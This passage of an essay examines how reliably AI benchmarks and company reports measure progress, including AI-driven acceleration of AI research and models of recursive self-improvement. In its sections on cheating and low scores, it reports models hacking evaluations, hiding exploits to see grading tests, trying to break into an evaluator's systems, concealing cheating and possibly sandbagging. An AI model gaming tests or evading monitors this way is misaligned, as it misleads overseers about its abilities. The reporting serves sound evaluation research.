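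OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points from run to run. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI said scores routinely shift in the final hours before a launch, and suggested that companies explain what changed whenever they revise a published figure. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy were more suspicious. They use "benchmaxxing" to mean re-running a test under different conditions until the score improves.

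Some of the edits favoured Anthropic and one was reversed, which looks more like haste than a plan. But Reuel and Hardy also found that OpenAI's system card didn't give the number of questions in the hallucination test. A fall from 4.2 to 2 per cent would be about two answers in a test of 100 questions, which could easily be luck, but 22 answers in a test of 1,000, which is hard to put down to chance.

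Two scores are comparable only if the models were tested with the same settings. Many reports, including TNW's, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the two scores came from different harnesses. In the same harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent and Sol 7.8 per cent, which is still a large improvement.

### Whether the model had met the material

Contamination is overlap between a benchmark's tasks and a model's training data. In the simplest case, the model has seen the questions with their answers and repeats them. Test-makers guard against this by keeping some questions private. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025), for example, describes a held-out set for measuring overfitting to the public questions.

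Private questions don't help much if they closely resemble the public ones. Overfitting normally means that a model learns its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. *ARC Prize 2025* describes a newer kind, in which a model learns a style of puzzle from public examples. It can then solve private puzzles it has never seen, but its skill may not extend much further.

ARC Prize's prompt presented the grids as plain numbers and mentioned neither the benchmark nor any colours. Gemini 3 Deep Think's written reasoning nevertheless included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which match the benchmark's own colour code. The model had almost certainly learned this code in training. This is strong evidence of contamination, but ARC Prize couldn't tell whether the exposure was deliberate or how much it had raised the score.

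Mistakes in an answer key can also help detect contamination. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that reviewers closely examined 99 physics questions from *Humanity's Last Exam* and found wrong or physically impossible official answers to 16 of them. A model that gives several of these wrong answers has probably seen the key, unless it made the same mistakes as the people who wrote the questions.

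Developers can also prepare for a test without seeing its questions. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's task collection came with public descriptions, and that many of the tasks in one important range of lengths resembled cybersecurity contests. A developer could have raised its model's time horizon by training on such contests. The model would have improved at them, but readers of the chart would have thought it had improved at long tasks in general.

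### Whether the model cheated

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, METR found GPT-5.6 Sol extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, Sol hid an exploit in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade its work.

Cheating of this kind can make a model look better at long tasks than it is. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that the agent had hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated in some apparently successful runs on tasks that take people more than eight hours. If an agent appears to complete half of the long tasks but one in five of those successes is false, its real success rate is 40 per cent.

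Discarding the suspicious runs doesn't necessarily solve the problem. When METR did this for Sol, it lost all its data on several of the most informative long tasks. The estimated time horizon was 71 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its own hacking tests, where a model has to find a hidden string of characters using only the permitted targets. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model analysed tried to cheat at least some of the time. The rate of attempts didn't consistently rise or fall with capability. When a configuration error made one test impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert.

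Asking a model about cheating is not a reliable check. The models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and often didn't mention it in their reasoning. AISI uses an AI monitor to flag suspicious runs and has people review the transcripts. It believes no cheating has inflated its published results, though it can't rule out undetected cheating. A score from a tester who only ran the automatic grader deserves much less trust, especially on long tasks.

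The tests are part of the problem. In its January revision, METR (2026) removed 15 tasks and changed 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the task was easy to cheat on or the scoring had errors. Training may help as well. OpenAI tested whether models given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond their authorised target. Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. That is encouraging, but OpenAI designed and ran the test itself.

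### Whether it gets the same question right every time

A model that solves a problem once may fail when someone repeats the question or changes a detail. Humanity's First Exam, which Google researchers released in November 2026, measures this with 544 questions that are easy for people. In one, the model must count the mugs without steam at the front of a picture of coffee mugs.

The questions come in families of four close variants. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. On a single try, the five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly, and given four attempts, they could solve every family. When scored on consistency across repeated attempts and all four variants, they averaged 86 per cent, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4. One weaker model scored 18.6 per cent on this measure, although it could solve nearly every family at least once.

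Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate test of vision, found that counting was especially difficult. The models' accuracy ranged from 4.6 to 27.5 per cent, and in an earlier round every model failed the same 62 per cent of the counting questions. When all models fail the same questions, a shared weakness is a more likely cause than chance, although faulty questions would have the same effect.

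Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five earlier models had failed at least once in four attempts, so the exam concentrates on known weak points. These results therefore don't mean that a leading model gets 3 per cent of everyday questions wrong. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon to test LLM* reports significant progress on the exam over the previous six months.

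Repeated runs can reveal differences between models that their first scores don't clearly show. On 25 engineering problems, GPT-6 Astra solved all of them in every run, while GPT-6 Sol solved only 16 in all three of its runs. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* (2026) notes that the uncertainty ranges of their first scores had overlapped. Apparent differences can also disappear when tests are repeated. The same paper found two gaps between versions of a model, but only one held in a new round of tests about a day later.

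### From single steps to long jobs

Small error rates matter more as jobs get longer. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, the job has $n$ steps, and one mistake ruins it. If the errors are independent, the chance of success is:

$$P=p^n$$

An agent that gets 97 per cent of steps right finishes a 20-step job 54 per cent of the time and a 100-step job only 5 per cent of the time. To finish the 100-step job half the time, it would need to get 99.3 per cent of steps right.

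In practice, errors tend to cluster because an agent is good at some jobs and bad at others, as GPT-5's repeated attempts at METR's tasks showed. For the same average error rate, clustering raises the chance of a flawless run. If the agent gets 99.9 per cent of steps right on half its jobs and 94.1 per cent on the other half, the average is still 97 per cent, but it now completes 45 per cent of the 100-step jobs, almost all of them from the half it is good at.

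Agents can also notice and fix mistakes. If the agent repairs a share $r$ of its errors before they do any damage, the formula becomes:

$$P=\bigl(1-(1-p)(1-r)\bigr)^n$$

| Assumption (97% of steps right on average) | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, no repairs | 54% | 5% |
| Good at half the jobs, poor at the rest, no repairs | 64% | 45% |
| Independent errors, 80% repaired | 89% | 55% |

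The simple formula is therefore a poor argument that AI can never do long jobs. Programmers also make many mistakes in a week and still deliver working software, because tests reveal most of them. Recovery is much harder when nothing reveals the error, as with a wrong assumption in a research plan. Recovery also requires the agent to act on the errors it notices, and the title of the engineering paper suggests that models don't always do that.

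### Who the humans in the baseline are

"Human level" may mean the performance of a couple of capable volunteers, a random sample of adults or the world's leading specialists. On the original private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, two people were tested, and they scored 97 and 98 per cent. Two people are enough to show that the puzzles can be solved, but too few to show how well people typically do. For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize used more testers, drawn from the general public.

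METR bases its time horizons on how long tasks take a very different group, professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average. METR says most of them attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They are also new to each project. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on the method, found that time horizons can differ by a large factor depending on whose times are used.

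Failed human attempts also matter, because METR averages only the successful times. If three of ten people finish a hard task in about four hours and seven give up, METR counts it as a four-hour task, even though most of the group couldn't finish it in the time they were willing to spend. An agent that completes the task has therefore done better than "four hours" suggests.

Humanity's Last Exam has the opposite problem. Its experts answered questions only in their own fields, so a model that scores 65 per cent is worse than each specialist at that specialist's subject, but it would easily beat any of them on the whole exam, which covers more than 100 subjects.

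### Whether the test measures the ability in its name

A test of "reasoning" has what psychologists call construct validity if people or machines with higher scores are better at reasoning, and not only at the test.

Mathematics makes up 41 per cent of Humanity's Last Exam, although the name suggests a test of everything. The Conversation (2026) argues that the exam is almost no guide to which model would be best for writing, project management or customer service. Scale AI, which helped to create the exam, says that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed-ended scientific questions, but would not by itself suggest that a model could do research autonomously or was AGI.

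Time horizons have a similar problem, because the length of task an AI can do depends on the kind of task. METR (2026) describes a follow-up study that applied its method to other fields. The study found horizons in mathematics similar to those in software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for work that involves looking at a computer screen. A model with a ten-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of 6 to 15 minutes on such work. The study is from July 2025, and AI has become better at using computers since. OpenAI reports 72.6 per cent for Astra on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, up from 65.7 per cent for Sol.

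The scoring method can also change what a test measures. METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole than when software checked it. Code can pass every automatic test and still be too badly organised to use, so such tests measure only part of programming skill.

One way to check validity is to see whether a score predicts anything outside the test. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's chance of success. If price reflects the hours involved and longer jobs are harder for AI, models should succeed less often on higher-priced jobs. METR's researcher didn't know why they don't. Either price is a poor guide to working time, or length is less closely related to difficulty on these jobs than on METR's own tasks.

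Another check is to compare two tests of the same ability that different people built in different ways. GPT-5 did far better on GDPval than on the Remote Labor Index, so either score alone would have given a very incomplete idea of its ability to do paid work.

### When a score is too low

A failure by a weak version of a model doesn't show the limit of AI, though sceptics sometimes quote one as if it did. In November 2026, a Korean reporter gave three AI tools 74 questions from South Korea's university entrance exam, 46 of them in mathematics. Claude Opus 5.5, a paid model, answered all 74 correctly, while the free version of ChatGPT got only 32 of the 46 mathematics questions right, according to The Korea Times' *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math* (2026).

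ChatGPT gave only two wrong answers and marked the other twelve as unconfirmed, so that result alone doesn't show that OpenAI's models struggle with school mathematics. One of them had produced hundreds of research results just weeks earlier. The file's formulas reached Claude as garbled text, so Claude converted the pages to images and read those. The free version of Perplexity left two questions unanswered because it couldn't read their graphs. The settings and tools differed, so the trial can't be used to rank the three companies' models.

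More computing and better software can raise a model's score considerably. The company Poetiq built a harness that lifted Gemini 3 Pro from 31 to 54 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, though the cost rose from $0.81 to $31 per puzzle. The lower score shows what a user gets cheaply, while the higher one is a better guide to what someone determined could achieve. The higher score matters more for judging whether AI could take over valuable research.

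Errors in the answer key lower scores too. On the 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a model that gave only correct answers would score at most 84 per cent. Restrictions on dangerous skills can also lower scores. *How to game the METR plot* suggests that such restrictions may explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed all six tasks in the two-to-four-hour range, most of which were hacking contests.

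A model might also do badly on purpose, for instance if it recognises a test and has a reason to appear less capable. METR (2026) has improved its automated monitors to catch deliberate underperformance as well as cheating. It also checks whether an agent had enough tokens to finish the task. Without such checks, a low score may only show that the tester didn't get the model to do its best.

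## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

Even a sound benchmark score doesn't show how much a model speeds up AI research. That speed-up is the link between capable AI and a singularity, and it is hard to measure. Counting the code that AI writes is easy but not very informative. Outsiders rarely have the data for a much more informative test, which is whether AI progress as a whole has sped up.

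### Why coding ten times as fast doesn't mean research ten times as fast

As with software releases, the slow parts of research limit how much AI can speed up the whole. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a kind of work takes up a fraction $f$ of the time and becomes $s$ times as fast, the overall gain is:

$$\text{total speed-up}=\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, including 40 days of coding. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the coding takes 4 days, but the other work still takes 60. The project now takes 64 days, so it is only 1.56 times as fast overall.

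| What AI speeds up | Days needed | Total speed |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, ten times as fast | 64 | 1.56× |
| Coding, instant | 60 | 1.67× |
| Coding, ten times as fast, and another 30 days of work, three times as fast | 44 | 2.27× |

Modest help with other work adds more to the overall speedup here than making coding instant. But the formula assumes that people keep doing the same work in the same proportions. When code is quick to write, researchers might test ten versions of an idea instead of one, and the formula leaves out that benefit.

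### Lines of code

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was also merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Tom's Hardware notes that these figures were unaudited and appeared days after Anthropic filed to go public.

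AI can write 80 per cent of the code and still do a smaller share of the work, because people decide what to build and review the result. Favaro and Clark say that human review has become a bottleneck, and that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the code also does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude shipped over 800 fixes for one class of error. The engineer in charge thought they would have taken a person four years, but the fixes, though useful, weren't equivalent to four years of progress towards a better model.

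Thomas Kwa of METR thinks the eightfold figure is still very informative. Kwa (2026) argues that if each line is as good and as concise as before, every standard economic model implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output. Some of his colleagues disagree. The assumption about conciseness seems to be the weak point. Many Anthropic staff think Claude's code is now about as good as human code, but it could be equally good and much longer.

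### Research benchmarks

Several benchmarks test research skills directly. METR's RE-Bench compares agents with human experts on open-ended machine-learning engineering problems. OpenAI has released MLE-Bench, which uses past Kaggle competitions, and PaperBench, which tests whether agents can reproduce recent research papers from scratch. When METR introduced RE-Bench in late 2024, agents beat the experts if both had two hours, but the experts beat the agents if both had more time, so a single score can depend heavily on the time limit.

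Newer models have made some of these tests much less useful. On CORE-Bench, an agent has to reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. Favaro and Clark report that AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that its most concrete task-based tests were also beginning to saturate, according to Benzinga (2026).

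Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Favaro and Clark warn that the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is. The gains were tiny in METR's expenditure-horizon trial, where volunteers had already found the easy improvements.

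As with the mathematics results, people set the goal in these tests, so a system could do very well on all of them and still need a person to direct it.

### Researchers' own estimates

Surveys of researchers can account for parts of their job that benchmarks leave out. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI.

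Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains what a fourfold productivity gain would literally mean. Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI if its technical staff could instead do all their work, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Redwood Research considers it very unlikely that AI helps that much. Favaro and Clark also expect that the true figure was somewhat lower than four.

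By October, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated their gain at about 12 times, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated this as very weak evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that the figure came from informal Slack polls answered with little effort, and that a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the company.

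The wording of the question also matters. In a separate survey, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the measure. The gap makes sense because people also use AI for tasks that weren't worth doing before. METR (2026) also concluded that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions.

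### Trials of working speed

The best reason to distrust self-reports is a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the trial's summary. Sixteen experienced developers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent and afterwards thought it had cut it by 20 per cent, but tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI.

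The slowdown finding is now out of date because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in a code editor, and agents have improved greatly since. But the trial still shows that experienced people can be wrong about whether AI is helping them at all, even right after doing the work.

METR (2026), a follow-up with newer tools, estimates that developers from the first trial took 18 per cent less time with AI and new recruits took 4 per cent less, which means they worked about 1.22 and 1.04 times as fast. Both confidence intervals include a small slowdown, ranging from 38 per cent less time to 9 per cent more for the first group and from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more for the second.

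The true gain could be much larger, because some developers opted out of the trial or left out certain tasks. Developers who rely heavily on AI have good reason to avoid a study that may take it away. Developers also now run several agents in parallel, so it is hard to measure how long each task took. METR therefore no longer considers the method reliable.

A trial inside an AI company would be more relevant, since maintaining open-source software is not the same as AI research. But it would probably have the same problem with volunteers, perhaps to a greater degree.

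### How much of the research AI does itself

The share of research that AI completes on its own is a more direct measure. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites a September report from Anthropic, according to which the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026.

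Other companies have disclosed less about this share. OpenAI says that practically every part of the company uses AI, and Google says that it uses AI in almost all work involving code, technical design or research ideas. Those statements describe how widely the companies use AI but don't measure how much it contributes. OpenAI's success rates for agents on research tasks of different lengths are more useful. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete.

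A rising share of research work done by AI can be misleading because research contributions differ so much in value. AI will take over the easiest work first, and one new training method may matter more than a thousand routine experiments. Anthropic's researchers told METR that progress still came mainly from people using AI as an assistant. In a response included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

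The best public example of autonomous research is an April 2026 safety project described by Favaro and Clark. Claude-based agents had to find ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured how much of the gap each method closed between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing, and designed every experiment themselves. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

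Anthropic has also tried to measure research judgement. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the human or the model had the better idea. It favoured Opus 4.5 over the human 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview 64 per cent.

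These were moments when the human had chosen badly, so the comparison favours the model. At 127 other moments, when the human had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 per cent of the time. If nine in ten of a researcher's decisions are good, these rates imply that Mythos Preview would have the better idea about 24 per cent of the time, so it could still be useful as an adviser but would be a poor replacement for the researcher.

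### Whether progress as a whole has sped up

If AI is accelerating AI research, better models should arrive faster. METR staff could check this while working inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

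METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, known as the AECI. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. With every developer's models included, the ratio was 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

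METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of it. If the pace of progress doubled and 80 per cent of the increase came from AI, progress would have run at 1.2 times the old rate without that contribution. AI would then have raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7, not 2.

That 80 per cent is a judgement rather than a measurement, and other causes can produce a similar pattern. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures, but attributed it to models that reason at length. The first such model appeared in September 2024, during METR's baseline period, so these models don't easily explain a further rise after October 2025, though another advance of that kind could. METR thinks factors other than AI probably influenced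 the acceleration in late 2025.

The index may also exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Even so, it is the best evidence available because it measures the results of research instead of the effort. Staff reported being 12 times as productive in the same month that METR estimated the company's acceleration at about twofold. By Amdahl's law, both could be true if AI made about 55 per cent of the work 12 times as fast and didn't help with the rest, but it is at least as likely that staff exaggerated somewhat.

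Doubling the pace of research is a large effect for a technology that people still use mainly as an assistant. It supports the claim that AI speeds up AI research, but it doesn't show that AI has taken over the research or that the speedup would sustain itself.

### What outsiders cannot see

Anthropic had the right to redact METR's report and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to check, but argues, reasonably, that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help competitors go faster too. Because of the redactions, the public has to rely on METR's judgement, even though METR says the redacted evidence often had several plausible interpretations.

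Public models can also give a different impression from internal ones. METR's estimate includes models that Anthropic hadn't released, while an earlier estimate of 1.7, in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, left out the newest of these. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue for a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change in the rate.

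Anthropic's public and private statements differed slightly. In August, it said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The private version was less certain, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), and METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

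Outsiders often estimate progress from computing power, which is easier to observe than research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave a strong reason to doubt this method in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in model capabilities, and that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models have typically been too high. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that he said most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and many used far fewer.

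Kaplan was replying to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had published the company's loss figures and proposed pretraining loss as a shared measure of progress. Pretraining loss is a model's average error when predicting text, so lower is better. Zvi reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then improved greatly by GPT-6.2.

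Kaplan welcomed the disclosure but showed that the measure misses what reinforcement learning adds. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but a much lower AECI score (137 against 149). Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their AECI scores rose from 130 to 140.

Kaplan's statement makes it more plausible that AI could accelerate progress without a matching increase in training compute. But algorithmic progress can come from people as well as AI, so its importance doesn't show how much of it is due to AI. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to test their ideas.

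*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Of the 20 who gave a clear view on whether companies would release models that could do AI research, half expected companies to keep such models internal and only a fifth expected a public release. The most common reason given for keeping them internal was competitive advantage, while those who expected a release cited the need for revenue.

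The sample is small and probably not representative. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and recruited many of them through papers or workshops on related topics, so people who take the idea seriously were more likely to take part. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. This could be because company researchers have better information, or because people who already expected such growth chose to work there.

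### A proposal for disclosure

In September 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed that governments consider requiring AI companies to report standard figures on research automation. They argue that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI systems that companies use internally or don't specify which figures to report. Pachocki of OpenAI and Clark of Anthropic are among the co-authors, so the proposal has some support within both companies.

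Companies would report what share of research contributions AI produces and how quickly algorithmic efficiency is improving. They would also disclose how they divide research spending among people, computing for experiments and computing to run AI researchers. They would report how they oversee their AI systems and any incidents involving them. The requirements would mainly apply to companies whose systems are among the best at AI research.

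The reports would go to governments and outside auditors, which partly answers McCandlish's concern about helping competitors. Chan and colleagues also suggest that governments fund independent measurement and consider placing auditors inside some companies, as US nuclear regulators do at power plants.

The figures would be much easier to compare if companies also agreed on definitions. If one company counted every bug fix as a research contribution and another counted only ideas that improved its next model, the shares of research they attributed to AI could differ greatly even if AI did the same work at both.

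## Working out whether faster AI research would keep accelerating by itself

Even complete disclosure would only show how fast AI research is going now. Better AI makes it easier to search for new ideas, but the remaining ideas are harder to find. Progress keeps speeding up by itself only if the first effect outweighs the second. Economists have equations for this, the basic ones requiring only school algebra.

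### One equation with three outcomes

Let $A$ be a measure of how good AI is. A common model of the feedback loop is:

$$\text{rate of change of } A = k\,A^{r}$$

The rate of change is the amount $A$ gains per month, not its percentage growth. The constant $k$ sets the overall pace, and $r$ sets how much a better AI helps with further improvements.

To see what $r$ does, compare one doubling of $A$ with the next. The second doubling has to add twice as much as the first, but AI is now twice as good, so it improves $2^r$ times as fast. Each doubling therefore takes $2/2^r$, or $2^{1-r}$, times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next four take this many months:

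| Doubling | $r=0.5$ | $r=1$ | $r=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 17 | 12 | 8.5 |
| 3rd | 24 | 12 | 6 |
| 4th | 34 | 12 | 4.2 |
| 5th | 48 | 12 | 3 |
| Total | 135 | 60 | 34 |

When $r$ is 1, every doubling takes the same time, which is ordinary exponential growth. When $r$ is 0.5, each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the last. AI still improves itself forever, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling.

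When $r$ is 1.5, each doubling takes only 0.71 times as long as the last. The total time for infinitely many doublings is then finite:

$$12+8.5+6+4.2+\dots=\frac{12}{1-0.707}\approx 41\text{ months}$$

This is a finite-time singularity. In Chalmers's example of AI designers who keep doubling their own speed, $r$ is 2.

### What determines r

The economist Charles Jones published a model of research in 1995 that many recent papers apply to AI:

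$$\text{rate of change of } A=\delta\,L^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

- $A$ is the level of technology. For AI, it usually means algorithmic efficiency, which is how little computing power is needed to reach a given level of capability.
- $L$ is the amount of research labour, and $\delta$ is a constant for how productive it is.
- $\lambda$ (lambda) measures how well research labour adds up. If $\lambda$ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. It is normally lower because researchers duplicate one another's work.
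- $\beta$ (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If $\beta$ is 0.5, the same researchers achieve about 29 per cent less percentage growth each time $A$ doubles.

With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on $A$ is $1-\beta$, so growth slows whenever $\beta$ is above zero. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies of past progress in software and AI, including one by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), which found that this feedback is too weak to sustain acceleration without help from other loops.

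Now suppose that AI does all the research. If a company has computing power $C$ and its algorithms become twice as efficient, it can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Research labour is then $L=C\times A$. As Ord explains, substituting this into Jones's equation gives:

$$\text{rate of change of } A=\delta\,(CA)^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}=\delta\,C^{\lambda}A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

If computing power stays constant, this is the equation from the start of the section, with $r=1+\lambda-\beta$. Progress accelerates by itself if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, meaning that the extra researchers speed up progress more than the harder ideas slow it down. For example, if $\lambda$ is 0.7 and $\beta$ is 0.5, then $r$ is 1.2 and each doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the last. If $\beta$ is 0.9 instead, $r$ is 0.8 and each doubling takes 15 per cent longer.

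In this model, the company gets more AI researchers but not cleverer ones. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on raising its own intelligence. On the other hand, the model assumes that AI has already replaced every human researcher and that a lack of computing power for experiments never slows the research.

### Estimates of r

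Researchers have tried to estimate these parameters from past progress in software. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) covers five fields and reports the ratio $\lambda/\beta$, also labelled $r$. This isn't the same number as Ord's $r$, but when AI does all the research, both are above 1 exactly when $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$.

| Field | Estimate of $\lambda/\beta$ | 90 per cent range |
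|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.58–1.07 |
| Linear programming (finding the best choice under constraints) | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs that test whether logical conditions can all hold) | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |

(The range for chess is approximate and comes from the reported standard error of 0.15.)

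Four of the five estimates are above 1, but only the estimate for SAT solvers has a range entirely above 1. Chess has by far the best data, because the developers of the open-source engine Stockfish record both their tests and the engine's progress. For Stockfish, $\lambda$ is 0.39 and $\beta$ is 0.48, so Ord's $r$ would be about 0.92. If AI did all the work on Stockfish, each doubling of the engine's efficiency would take about 6 per cent longer than the last.

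The other four estimates are much weaker. For each field, Erdil and colleagues had a single figure for how fast efficiency had grown, and they measured research effort by counting paper authors. Many things could distort that comparison. For example, if some of the progress came from larger experiments instead of more researchers, the estimate would overstate how much the researchers contributed.

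The estimated ratio also depends on the statistical method. For Stockfish, simply dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort gives 2.4. This is almost three times the more careful estimate, and the two fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

The ratio also doesn't determine how fast any acceleration would be. If $\lambda$ is 0.3 and $\beta$ is 0.2, the ratio is 1.5 and each doubling takes 7 per cent less time than the last. If they are 0.9 and 0.6, the ratio is still 1.5, but each doubling takes 19 per cent less time. The two parameters are hard to estimate separately because research effort and technology have usually both grown steadily. In data on the whole US economy, effort and technology moved together so closely that 66 years of figures held only about as much information as three independent observations.

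Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, looked at computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They put a lot of probability on values of $r$ above 1, but their ranges extend below 1, and they consider the data on both effort and progress very imperfect. The historical record therefore isn't enough to tell whether $r$ is above or below 1, but it does make self-sustaining acceleration plausible enough to take seriously.

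### Why a singularity needs ever-shorter turns of the loop

Even if $r$ is above 1, a singularity doesn't follow. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but AI improves in steps. Developers have to design, train and test a new system before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time.

In the example where $r$ is 1.5, suppose each turn of the loop doubles $A$. The first turn takes 12 months and the second takes 8.5. For $A$ to reach infinity after 41 months, the nineteenth turn would have to take less than a day and the fifty-first less than a second. No human or AI could plausibly design and train a better model in a second.

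Suppose that no turn can take less than one month. The first eight turns are unaffected and bring $A$ to 256 times its starting level after about 38 months. The ninth turn would have taken three weeks but now takes a month, as does every turn after it. By month 41, when the original series would have reached infinity, $A$ is about 1,000 times its starting level. From then on it doubles every month, which is about 4,000-fold growth a year. This growth is exponential, so there is no finite-time singularity, but people would still find it extremely hard to follow.

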